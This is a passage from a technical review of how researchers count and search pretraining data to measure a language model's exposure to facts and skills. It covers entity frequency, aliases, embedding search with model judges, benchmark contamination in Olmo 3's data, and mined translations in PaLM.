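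Calderon and colleagues tested the old forecast only indirectly, because they measured rarity by page views, and even an unpopular Wikipedia page may concern facts that appear in many other documents. Model size still matters for rarer facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,300 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, but even the largest model couldn't reliably name the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

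Li also found that newer models knew no more of these facts than older models of the same size. In reasoning, by contrast, small models have quickly caught up with older large ones. Li's explanation is that better training can compress a procedure into fewer parameters, but the founding year of a particular contest has to be stored because it can't be worked out from anything else.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and used an automated system to check whether the references were real. The quality of the references, from 0 to 1, fitted this equation:

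quality = σ(α log₁₀P + β log₁₀S + γ)

P is the number of parameters and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The function σ turns the sum into an S-shaped curve, so quality starts flat near 0, climbs, and levels off near 1. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the curve to the data. Across 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the formula accounted for 60% of the variation in quality.

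Around the middle of the curve, a Llama model ten times as large scored about 0.22 higher, while a topic with ten times as many works scored only about 0.08 higher. The second figure probably understates the effect of exposure. S counts works in a catalogue of publications, not in the training data, and a topic with more papers also has more facts to remember, so each fact isn't repeated ten times as often.

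### Arithmetic and the performance gap

Counting can also test whether a model has learned a general procedure. A model that has learned to multiply should do as well with 23 as with 24, even if one of those numbers appears more often in its training data. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) tested this on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and two smaller models. All three were trained on the Pile, so the researchers could count how often each number appeared.

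They took 100 numbers below 100, multiplied each by every number from 1 to 50, and worked out the model's average accuracy for each of the 100. They then calculated the performance gap:

Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of terms − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

They also tried addition and converting units of time. For time units, the frequency in the table is how often the number appears within five words of the unit.

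| GPT-J's task | Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 points |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 points |
| Decades to years | 2 | 76.5% | 38.8 points |
| Decades to years | 8 | 99.6% | 0 points |

A gap of 77.6 points means that GPT-J got at least 77.6% of multiplications right for the most common numbers and at most 22.4% for the least common. The average accuracy of 35.9% describes neither group well. Even the less common numbers each appeared in the Pile millions of times.

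Some of the apparent effect of frequency may come from difficulty. Small and round numbers are common in text and also easy to multiply, so a model might do better with 10 than with 87 even if both appeared equally often in its training data. Razeghi and colleagues didn't claim that frequency caused the gap, and they didn't retrain a model to test this. The gap can close, as it did on the decades task. Converting decades to years only requires appending a zero, and with eight examples GPT-J did this for both common and uncommon numbers.

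Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, tested when the effect appears during training. They repeated the arithmetic and TriviaQA tests on checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved throughout training, and counted only the text each checkpoint had trained on. A correlation between frequency and accuracy appeared only after 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training, and mainly in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. For multiplication, the performance gap between frequent and rare numbers widened as training continued.

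Models with fewer than a billion parameters rarely answered correctly, so their accuracy could vary little with how common a number was. The lack of a correlation in these models therefore doesn't show that they had learned to treat all numbers alike. The larger models seem to have improved first on common numbers, which is why the gap between common and rare numbers grew as they got better.

The gap has to shrink again as a model approaches perfect accuracy. If a model is 99.6% accurate and all its mistakes involve the least frequent tenth of terms, its accuracy on those terms is still 96%, so the gap can be no more than 4 points. Today's leading models rarely get two-digit multiplication wrong, so their gap on Razeghi and colleagues' test must be small. Researchers would need a task on which these models still make mistakes to find out whether frequency still affects their calculations.

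A model that can multiply any two numbers has learned the procedure, so the frequency of each number in pretraining data no longer predicts much about its accuracy. Evaluators could apply the same reasoning to a dangerous skill by comparing performance on common and uncommon materials. A large gap would suggest that the model can only handle familiar cases, while a small gap at moderate accuracy would suggest a more general skill.

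### Finding mentions that aren't names

Documents often refer to an entity without naming it. An article about the American football player Josh Allen might mention the Buffalo Bills once and then write "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team". In the same article, "Buffalo" might also mean the city. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, annotated the whole of English Wikipedia to keep track of such references. They combined three sources:

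- Hyperlinks, which Wikipedia's editors add by hand. These are very reliable, but editors usually link only the first mention in an article.
- An entity linker, which identifies later mentions by name.
- Coreference resolution, in which a program groups expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "the Bills", "the team" and "their".

The result covers about 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities. Gottesman and colleagues split the articles into 10.5 million chunks and trained 12 small models on them, so they could tell exactly when each model had trained on a mention of each entity.

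They compared this index with string searches for 1,000 entities, using a language model to judge whether each retrieved chunk referred to the entity. The index found more correct chunks than string search did for 66% to 80% of entities, depending on the type of string search. More than 97% of the chunks it retrieved were correct, even when it retrieved many. Precision fell to 84% for a case-sensitive search for the entity's main name, and to 27% for a search that ignored capitalization and included nicknames and abbreviations.

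Adding more names to a string search can therefore make the count less accurate overall. Li avoided the problem by dropping questions about researchers who share a name with other people. That makes the remaining counts more reliable, but a safety researcher may need to keep a question even if it involves an ambiguous abbreviation.

High precision here means only that a chunk mentions the entity, and the chunk may still not state the fact. Only a third of the documents that Kandpal and colleagues read contained enough information to answer the question. But the improved counts predicted accuracy well. For a model with a billion parameters, the number of chunks mentioning both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than the number mentioning either one, or the page views that many studies use to measure popularity.

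Frequency didn't explain everything. The model knew some facts at one checkpoint and got them wrong at a later one, even though they had appeared more than 1,000 times in between. Among very frequent facts, those the model answered correctly had appeared more often with both entities named in full. A model may learn more from a hundred documents that spell out both names than from a hundred that use "he" and "the city", though Gottesman and colleagues haven't tested this by rewriting the text.

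The annotation also takes a lot of compute. Annotating 3.6 billion tokens took five days on eight high-end GPUs. At that rate, Olmo 3's training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens would take about 66,000 GPU-days, and most of it has no Wikipedia-style links to help identify entities.

### One entity, several names

A model may know a fact but fail to produce it when a question uses an unfamiliar name. The largest Pythia model correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ, but when asked for the occupation of Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, it answered "actor". *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a test built from 14,672 facts. The test changes only the name in each question, using alternatives that Wikipedia redirects to the main article.

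Minor changes in spelling or punctuation seldom mattered. Pseudonyms, birth names and abbreviations mattered more, and initialisms such as "NYT" for *The New York Times* were especially hard. Sometimes a model failed with the standard name but succeeded with another.

Nishida and colleagues then counted how often the entity appears in each model's training corpus under any name, and how often it appears under the particular name in the question. Because common entities tend to have common names, they calculated each count's partial correlation with accuracy, which is the correlation that remains after taking the other count into account. A value of 0 means that the count doesn't help predict accuracy once the other is known.

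| Model | Name in the question | Frequency of the entity | Frequency of that name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | Standard | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | Alternative | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | Standard | 0.113 | −0.032 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | Alternative | 0.065 | 0.114 |

When a question uses an entity's standard name, the useful count is the total across all of the entity's names. Text about David Guetta under his alias Jack Back, for example, seems to help a model answer questions about David Guetta. When a question uses an alternative name, both the total and the count for that name matter, and in the larger model the count for that name matters more. A chemical can have a common name, a systematic name and several trade names, so a researcher should report both the total and the count for the name used in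 the question.

All these correlations are small. The largest, 0.148, accounts for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy that the other count leaves unexplained. Kandpal and colleagues' curve looks much smoother because each point averages at least 500 questions. Counts predict a model's accuracy well over a large group of questions but poorly on any single question.

### Familiarity as a shortcut

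Frequency can also affect which answer a model gives when it hasn't learned the right one. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about 15 times as large, but France appears about three times as often in OLMo 2's training corpus, so a model that chooses the name that appears more often will answer France.

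Chan and colleagues counted how often each country had appeared by each checkpoint in the training of OLMo 2 models, merging different names for the same country. At each checkpoint, they also fitted a simple statistical model that predicted the language model's choices from three features: which country had appeared more often so far, which came first in the question, and which was really larger. They then left out one feature at a time. If the predictions got much worse without a feature, the language model's choices had followed it.

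The models' choices went through up to three phases. Models first favoured the country mentioned more often, then whichever came in a particular position, first or last. Some later chose the larger country. The 32-billion-parameter model reached this third phase after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model after about a trillion. The 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models never reached it.

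The researchers also tested other comparisons, including the sizes of US states and the birth years of famous people, and asked for both the larger and the smaller value in each. At the earliest checkpoint of the largest model, frequency was the best predictor of the model's choices in 15 of the 18 versions. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where the more familiar name is usually wrong. Partial knowledge of the answers therefore doesn't explain why the model chose familiar names.

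To test whether the data caused this, Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters on altered corpora. When they made all countries appear about equally often, the early preference for frequent names became much weaker. The models learned to compare areas correctly when such comparisons made up 0.1% of the tokens, but not when they made up 0.01%. Even after learning, the models were more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent country.

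A model that picks the more familiar option can often identify the larger of two countries, because larger countries tend to appear more often in text. In a multiple-choice test such as WMDP, the same shortcut could raise a score above chance if the correct options contain more familiar terms than the wrong ones. Researchers could check for this by counting how often each option's terms appear in the pretraining data, or by reversing the question so that the familiar option becomes wrong.

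### Low counts, zero counts and missing entities

A low count doesn't guarantee that a model will fail. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters on 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the documents that contained both names, then looked for the cutoff that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. In English, the best cutoff was 108 documents, and it classified 82% of facts correctly. The model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so a rule that always predicted success would have been almost as accurate.

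In Catalan, the model recalled 384 facts whose counts were below the cutoff. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to English text about the same facts, especially where the names are similar in both languages. A count in one language can therefore miss exposure that came through another. It can also be too high, because names like "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, and a string search counts both languages together.

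Zero counts are a harder problem because researchers tend to discard them. Kandpal and colleagues dropped every question with no relevant documents, reasoning that the linker had probably made a mistake. When Nishida and colleagues analysed frequencies, they kept a question only if the linker had found both the entity and the particular name at least once. For the models trained on the Pile, this left 4,284 of their 30,560 combinations of fact and name, or 14%.

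There are good reasons to leave out facts with a count of zero: the linker makes mistakes, and zero has no logarithm, so it can't be plotted on the usual graph. But leaving them out means these studies can't show how models perform on facts that are truly missing from their training data, which is the case a developer cares about most after trying to filter out hazardous text. If a dangerous fact has a count of zero in the filtered corpus, the developer still has to find out whether the fact is gone or the linker missed it, for example by reading a sample of documents that mention just one of the entities.

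Some questions have no suitable pair of entities. None of these studies counted entities for WMDP, and the method would suit only the WMDP questions whose answer is a name. A harmless example of a question it would not suit is why bread dough rises more slowly in a cold kitchen. The answer is that yeast is less active at low temperatures. An entity linker could find bread and yeast, but most documents that mention both are recipes, and many of those never explain the effect of cold.

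## Searching by meaning with embeddings and model judges

A search by meaning might connect the question about dough in a cold kitchen with a page explaining that yeast works slowly at low temperatures, even if the page never mentions bread. A string search or an entity count would miss that page. Usually, a program first ranks the training texts by how close they are in meaning to the test question. Then a person or a language model reads the closest ones and decides whether they contain what is needed to answer the question.

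### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a text. The neural network that produces it has learned to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the comparison works.

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

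Suppose the question about dough has the vector (3, 4), a page about yeast has (4, 3), and a page about car insurance has (4, −3). Each vector has length 5. The question's similarity to the yeast page is (12 + 12) ÷ 25 = 0.96, and its similarity to the insurance page is (12 − 12) ÷ 25 = 0. The maximum similarity is 1, which occurs when two vectors point in the same direction.

Nearest-neighbour search finds the training texts whose vectors are most similar to the question's. The simplest method compares the question with every text. Faster methods skip most of the comparisons but may miss some neighbours. Long documents need splitting first, because one vector for a whole book would mix its topics together.

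Embedding a corpus takes a lot of computing. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end GPUs to embed 260 gigabytes of text, which included 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. At that rate, embedding all of the pretraining data would take about 1,600 GPU-days, still far less than the 66,000 that annotating every entity would take.

### Why the matches need a judge

Two programming exercises with the same topic and style can have similar embeddings even if solving one doesn't help with the other. Spiesberger and colleagues compared cosine similarity with a judge's verdicts on 128,408 pairs of test items and training texts. Less than 1% of pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were semantic duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60% to 85% above 0.8. A strict cut-off would therefore miss many duplicates and still include some false matches.

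*A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) identifies the choice of threshold as the main limitation of embedding similarity. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) proposed replacing the threshold with a language model's judgment. An embedding search finds the training texts most similar to each test item, and a strong language model, originally GPT-4, decides whether any of them is too close. In that paper's tests, n-gram matching missed many rephrased items, while embedding search alone produced many false positives even with a high threshold.

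In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA measured how much a judge adds. It altered questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, then mixed the altered questions with others from similar benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, n-gram overlap alone detected 26.3% of the altered questions, embedding similarity 61.2%, and the judge 87.5%, all without a false alarm. On GPQA, the judge detected 79.1%, with one false alarm among 12,032 unrelated questions.

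Some changes made questions much harder to trace back to their source than others did. The table shows how often at least one of the three methods succeeded.

| Change to the question | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (a verbatim copy) | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Only the beginning kept | 90.2% | 68.8% |
| Problem made more general | 73.6% | 65.0% |
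| Words deleted | 67.1% | 55.3% |

Some of the most heavily altered questions could no longer be traced to their source, so missing one isn't always a mistake. The larger weakness is that the judge normally reads only shortlisted pairs. NVIDIA selects about 20 candidates for each test question, and any duplicate outside that group stays in the training data.

When NVIDIA ran the full procedure on its real post-training data, the judge found severe contamination in only about 3% of the shortlisted pairs. As a result, NVIDIA removed 20,671 training samples, or 0.09% of the data. These samples matched questions from 22 of 30 benchmarks, including a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test. Some of these problems were in the data as Chinese translations, which shared almost no n-grams with the originals.

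Many developers still rely on string matching. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models, searched all of the models' training data for 8-grams from 208 benchmarks. It reports that contamination is rare, with matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data, but acknowledges that the method can't find paraphrased or translated items.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

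Spiesberger and colleagues searched for semantic duplicates of four benchmarks in Olmo 3's training data. They embedded all the data used to post-train the Instruct version of the model and a random 1% of the pretraining and midtraining data, sampled to preserve the mix of sources. They compared each test item with about 350 million texts.

For the two programming benchmarks, they took the 0.1% of texts in each of five datasets that were most similar to each item. A Gemini model then judged 100 of these per dataset, either the closest 100 or a random sample. It counted a pair as duplicates if the training text posed the same task, posed a harder task that included it, or supplied the main insight. A stronger Gemini model checked the flagged pairs.

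| Benchmark | Content | Semantic duplicates found |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Basic Python problems | For every problem |
| CodeForces | Competitive programming problems | For 75.9% of problems |
| ZebraLogic | Logic-grid puzzles | A few, besides many verbatim copies |
| MuSR | Murder mysteries to solve by reasoning | None |

Checking only the closest match for each CodeForces problem would have missed most of the contamination, because just 28.4% of the problems had a semantic duplicate as their closest match. Easier problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

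No text in the sample was very similar to a MuSR mystery. The highest similarity was about 0.4, and the researchers found no duplicates when they read the top matches. This is fairly good evidence that the post-training data, which they embedded in full, contains no duplicates. The evidence is weaker for the pretraining data, because if the full corpus contained 50 duplicates of a mystery, a random 1% sample would miss all of them about 60% of the time.

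The researchers also labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the first judge's errors. The judge correctly flagged at least 96% of the pairs in which both texts had the same task. But it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the test item was a special case of the training problem. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of pairs that weren't duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues treat their results as lower bounds because the judge missed more duplicates than it wrongly flagged. The share of items with at least one duplicate is less certain to be a lower bound, because a single false alarm can add an item to the count. The judge flagged 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs, so 100 unrelated texts would produce four or five false duplicates before the second check. But about 90% of MBPP problems had a duplicate as their closest match, so false alarms probably don't explain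 much of the result.

Standard decontamination would have removed very few of these duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues tested several published methods on the pairs they had confirmed. The best single method, the search for shared 50-character strings used for GPT-4, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the methods combined removed 10.9% and 0.6%. These figures somewhat understate how well string matching works, because the Olmo team had already used it to clean the data, and the remaining duplicates were probably the ones it tends to miss.

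### How common the duplicates are

Finding one duplicate for every MBPP problem doesn't show how many times a model meets each problem. To estimate that, Spiesberger and colleagues used the random samples from the most similar 0.1% of texts. About 40% of the sampled MBPP matches were duplicates, which gives:

0.1% × 40% = 0.04%, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples

This is the rate for any one MBPP problem, and Spiesberger and colleagues consider it conservative. They counted every text outside the top 0.1% as a non-duplicate, and the judge missed some duplicates within the top 0.1%.

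The rate may also be too high, at least for pretraining. If each of the 257 problems in MBPP's test set had separate duplicates at that rate, the duplicates would make up about 10% of all training texts, but code of every kind makes up only 7% of the tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Either many texts duplicate several problems at once, as a long code file could, or the rate doesn't hold for pretraining data. The second explanation is plausible because the sampling took as many matches from a post-training set of 169,000 prompts as from a pretraining sample of hundreds of millions of texts.

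The rate also shouldn't be applied to other skills. MBPP consists of common beginner programming exercises, while MuSR's mysteries came from a purpose-built generator and seem to have no duplicates.

### What training on duplicates does to scores

To test whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models, or trained existing models further on a small dataset. They split each benchmark in half, trained on duplicates of one half, and tested on both. The fine-tuning data contained no duplicates of items in the other, held-out half.

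Spiesberger and colleagues also tested each model on a control benchmark, a different test of a similar ability. If training improves scores on the held-out items but not on the control, the model has learned something about the kind of question in the held-out items without gaining the broader ability. They call this shallow generalization.

In the first set of experiments, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct was trained only on the duplicates, with worked answers written by Claude Opus 4.5. The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, and the control for MBPP was HumanEval, another programming test. The ranges cover different ways of making duplicates or choosing similar texts.

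| Training texts | MuSR, held-out half | TrueDetective | MBPP, held-out half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 28.3% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact duplicates | 87.3% | 27.7% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar texts that aren't duplicates | 65.3–68.6% | 25.1–26.7% | 48.8% | 53.1% |

Training on duplicates of half the MuSR mysteries raised accuracy on the other half by 20 to 22 points, about as much as on the duplicated half. TrueDetective scores barely changed. The MuSR gain was about 5 points smaller when a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the worked answers, so part of the gain came from the quality of those answers.

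On ZebraLogic, exact duplicates raised accuracy on the held-out half by 6.5 points, but semantic duplicates didn't help, and one way of making them lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Accuracy on the control, a science test called ARC-Challenge, stayed about the same. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the benchmark.

The second set of experiments used a more realistic rate of duplication. Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary post-training examples with semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries. Each mystery had four duplicates, which matches the estimated MBPP rate of 4 in 10,000. The table shows accuracy on the held-out mysteries after ten passes through the data.

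| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the held-out mysteries by 10 to 11 points in all three models. For Olmo 3, the gap appeared only after the fifth pass, and part of the final gap came from the model without duplicates getting worse.

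The amount of exposure in this experiment is only partly realistic. The model trained for ten passes on four duplicates of each mystery, an effective exposure of 40, and MuSR duplicates made up 5% of the training set. In a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens, the same number of duplicates would be spread among far more unrelated text. The experiment shows what would happen if MuSR were as heavily duplicated in post-training data as MBPP seems to be, but MuSR is duplicated less than that.

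The evidence that the learning was shallow is weaker than the evidence that scores rose. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. ARC-Challenge tests science knowledge, which has little to do with logic grids. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend control tests on which a model scores well above chance.

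HumanEval is the best of the three controls because it tests the same ability as MBPP, and Olmo 3 could already solve more than half of it. It was also the only control that improved, gaining almost 12 points after training on semantic duplicates of MBPP. That was more than the gain on MBPP itself, while training on exact duplicates lowered HumanEval scores by 6 points. Training on varied solutions to basic problems seems to have made the model better at programming in general. Whether semantic duplicates teach a real skill or only a narrow trick may therefore depend on the subject.

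### Similarity doesn't measure exposure

The fine-tuning results are evidence against using similarity alone, without a judge, to measure exposure. Training on the non-duplicate texts closest to MBPP raised accuracy on it by only 2.4 points, which is within the margin of error. For ZebraLogic, the closest texts were mostly much easier puzzles, and training on them lowered accuracy from 36.9% to 22.9%. The MuSR result is weaker evidence because even the closest texts weren't very close.

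In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) tested whether models do better on tasks with closer matches in pretraining data, as they should if similarity measures useful exposure. They compared test examples with every document in C4 and the Pile, and recorded the similarity of the closest document and the average for the closest 1,000. Across the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of tests, the correlation between similarity and performance for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters was 0.08 using the closest document and 0.07 using the closest 1,000. Neither was statistically significant. Within each task, the questions the model answered correctly were no closer to the Pile than the ones it got wrong.

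One of their experiments shows why. Pythia could tell whether a post came from a forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science, but it did no better than guessing at whether a post had appeared before or after noon. The posts were equally similar to the training data in both tasks. That similarity came from their subject and wording, which don't reveal the time of day.

Yauney and colleagues did find a relationship between similarity to the training data and performance when they kept the task the same and changed the language. The model did better in English, the main language of the Pile, than on translations. They caution that all the benchmark questions may have been so similar to the training data that the remaining differences didn't matter, and that they tested no models larger than about 7 billion parameters.

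Entity counts, by contrast, predict accuracy on factual questions. One difference is that a count shows how many documents mention an entity, while a high similarity score can come from a single document. To estimate exposure from an embedding search, a researcher has to judge a sample of the matches and count the useful ones, as Spiesberger and colleagues did for MBPP.

### SoftMatcha 2, between exact and semantic search

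Embedding a whole passage loses the order and choice of its words, and exact search finds only identical wording. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a search engine that matches a phrase word by word but accepts words with similar meanings. It combines a suffix array, the sorted index that infini-gram uses, with an embedding for each word.

The difficulty is the number of combinations. If each word in a ten-word phrase has ten possible substitutes, there are ten billion phrases to look up. SoftMatcha 2 avoids this by building them up one word at a time. For "olympics gold medal", it works like this:

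1. List the words similar to "olympics" and keep those that occur in the corpus.
2. Add words similar to "gold" to each of them, and keep only the two-word phrases that occur in the corpus.
3. Do the same with words similar to "medal".

The search discards most combinations early because nobody has written them. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches took less than 0.3 seconds.

The similarity of two phrases depends mostly on their worst-matching pair of words. If cᵢ is the cosine similarity of the words in position i, then:

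similarity = 1 − log₁₀₀₀₀(1 + Σ(10000^(1 − cᵢ) − 1))

For "gold medal" and "bronze medals", the word similarities are 0.63 and 0.85, and the formula gives 0.62, just below the lower of the two. SoftMatcha 2 also allows missing or extra words, with a smaller penalty for words like "the" that carry little information.

Yoneda and colleagues used it to check 2,564 items from seven benchmarks against FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. They followed the method of infini-gram mini but used strings of ten tokens and accepted matches with a similarity of at least 0.6. Exact matching flagged 338 items, or 13.2%. The soft search flagged another 36, and when the researchers read these, they confirmed 29:

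- Eighteen had nearly the same wording as the test item. One MMLU question about electric circuits had escaped exact matching because the web page left out the word "in".
- Eleven had the same wording with different numbers. For example, a MATH problem gives the sum of two numbers as 25 and their difference as 11, while the web page gives 139 and 19, followed by the solution.

The soft search mostly finds copies with small edits. It raised the number of flagged items by about a tenth and added none from HumanEval or GPQA. Because it compares single words, it can't match "U.S." with "United States", and it would rarely find a function that solves the same problem in another way.

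Words with similar embeddings can also have quite different meanings. In a search for "olympics gold medalist", "olympics silver medalist" scored higher than "olympic gold medallist". A researcher looking for documents that state a particular fact would have to check for such matches, since changing one word can make a statement false.

### When a duplicate is ordinary practice

One objection to these contamination figures is that a semantic duplicate of a common task is just an example of the skill. Many people learning to program write a function that flattens a nested list, and few would say that this spoils a later test. Spiesberger and colleagues themselves raise the related objection that developers may deliberately train models on every common task, and that these models can be useful even if they generalise poorly beyond those tasks.

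The kinds of duplicates they found lend some support to the objection. A language model sorted 2,350 confirmed pairs by how the two texts in each pair were related.

| How the training text relates to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same wording | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Translated into another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
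| The complementary problem, with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| A more general problem that includes the item | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| A different problem, solved by the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Only about 30% of the MBPP duplicates and 27% of the CodeForces duplicates restate the test problem. Most of the rest are different problems that need the same method. For example, one MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The calculation is the same if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but recognizing that takes some skill.

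Practice is just as hard to distinguish from contamination in the other studies. Yoneda and colleagues classed "What is 163/4?" as leakage of the MMLU question "What is 123/8?", although learning to divide requires practising on other numbers. NVIDIA instructs its judge to count a training problem as contamination if it differs from a test problem only in surface details and the same method solves both, but not if the two share only general knowledge. A small change to those instructions could reclassify many examples of practice as contamination, or the reverse.

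A duplicate may also be a poor example to learn from. One match for an MBPP problem about the volume of a sphere is a single line of C-style code that returns the wrong volume because it computes 4/3 with integer division, which gives 1. The judge labeled it equivalent because its instructions were to compare the tasks and ignore the solutions.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the score is for. If MBPP is supposed to show that a model can solve unfamiliar problems, then having a semantic duplicate of every problem in the training data undermines it, even if the duplicates arose innocently. If a score is supposed to show whether a model can do a particular harmful task, training on similar examples doesn't make the danger less real, but it leaves open how far the ability extends to variations that the training data don't cover. The HumanEval result suggests that the ability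 can extend quite far when the training examples are varied.

For a knowledge question like those in WMDP, a researcher would ask the judge whether a training text states the fact that the question depends on, rather than whether two tasks are the same. The researcher would then estimate the number of such texts from a sample of matches. This method would cover questions with no suitable pair of entities, including the one about dough.

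Procedures are harder to search for, because a text can teach a method without resembling the test question. Most of the CodeForces duplicates share only an algorithm with the test problem, and the search could find them only when their embeddings were close. It would miss texts that teach the same algorithm in a very different setting, and nobody knows how many of these exist.

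## Finding the documents that teach a procedure

To find the slope of a line through two points, you divide the difference in height by the horizontal distance. An algebra textbook gives the formula, a JavaScript charting function implements it, and an exam solution applies it to one pair of points. Each of these texts could help a model learn the procedure, but they have few words in common. Some may never use the word "slope", and many pages that do are about skiing.

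Researchers have tried searching for complete examples of a skill, counting pairs of related phrases, and estimating which training documents affected a model's answers. Counting pairs, such as pairs of names, doesn't work for a procedure because its numbers or materials change with every use.

### Translations in PaLM's training data

Translation is one of the easier skills to search for, because it leaves the same content in two languages. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, looked for it in the 780 billion training tokens of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM could translate even though its developers hadn't deliberately included translation examples. The search had four steps:

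1. Split the training data into instances, each a whole document or a fragment of up to 2,048 tokens.
2. Label the language of every token, and keep the instances that contain a run of English and a run of one of 44 other languages.
3. Split these instances into sentences, and embed the sentences with a model that gives translations similar vectors.
4. Match each sentence in the less common language to the closest one in the other language, and keep the pair if the two are close enough.

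The second step found bilingual text in 1.4% of instances. The fourth found at least one translated sentence in 0.34% of instances, and more than 30 million translation pairs in total. Each of the 44 languages had thousands of pairs.

Only a minority of bilingual text contains translations. Of the 100 English-French instances the researchers read, 20% contained ordinary translations and another 20% contained related content, such as a summary in the other language. In 55%, the English and French text had different content, often because a web page combined unrelated texts or a bibliography listed titles in their original language. The other 5% were errors.

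The mined pairs seem to be good. A small translation system trained on 3.3 million of the French-English pairs scored 37.3 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. The same system scored 38.1 when trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset. The total of 30 million is probably too low, since the search covered only pairs that included English and couldn't detect translations of single words or phrases.

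The search also showed how translations are laid out in the training data. Many are labeled in their own language, such as "Français:", but researchers usually prompt models with "French:". Switching to the native labels raised PaLM's average score for translating out of English from 31.1 to 45.0 on chrF, a similar measure based on characters. The score rose mainly because PaLM wrote in the right language 97% of the time, up from 69%. The difference disappeared when the prompt included five example translations. Finding the texts that teach a skill can therefore reveal that a test has underestimated a model's ability.

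### Training without the translations

Briakou and colleagues tested whether the translations mattered by training smaller versions of PaLM on datasets of equal size, replacing one kind of text after another. The table shows average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English with no examples in the prompt.

| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
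|---|---|---|
| All kinds of text | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Training examples containing translations made up only 0.5% of the data, but the smaller model lost more than half its score without them. The larger model lost 1.8 points, or 3.0 when the prompt included five examples. It seems to have learned much of the skill from other text.

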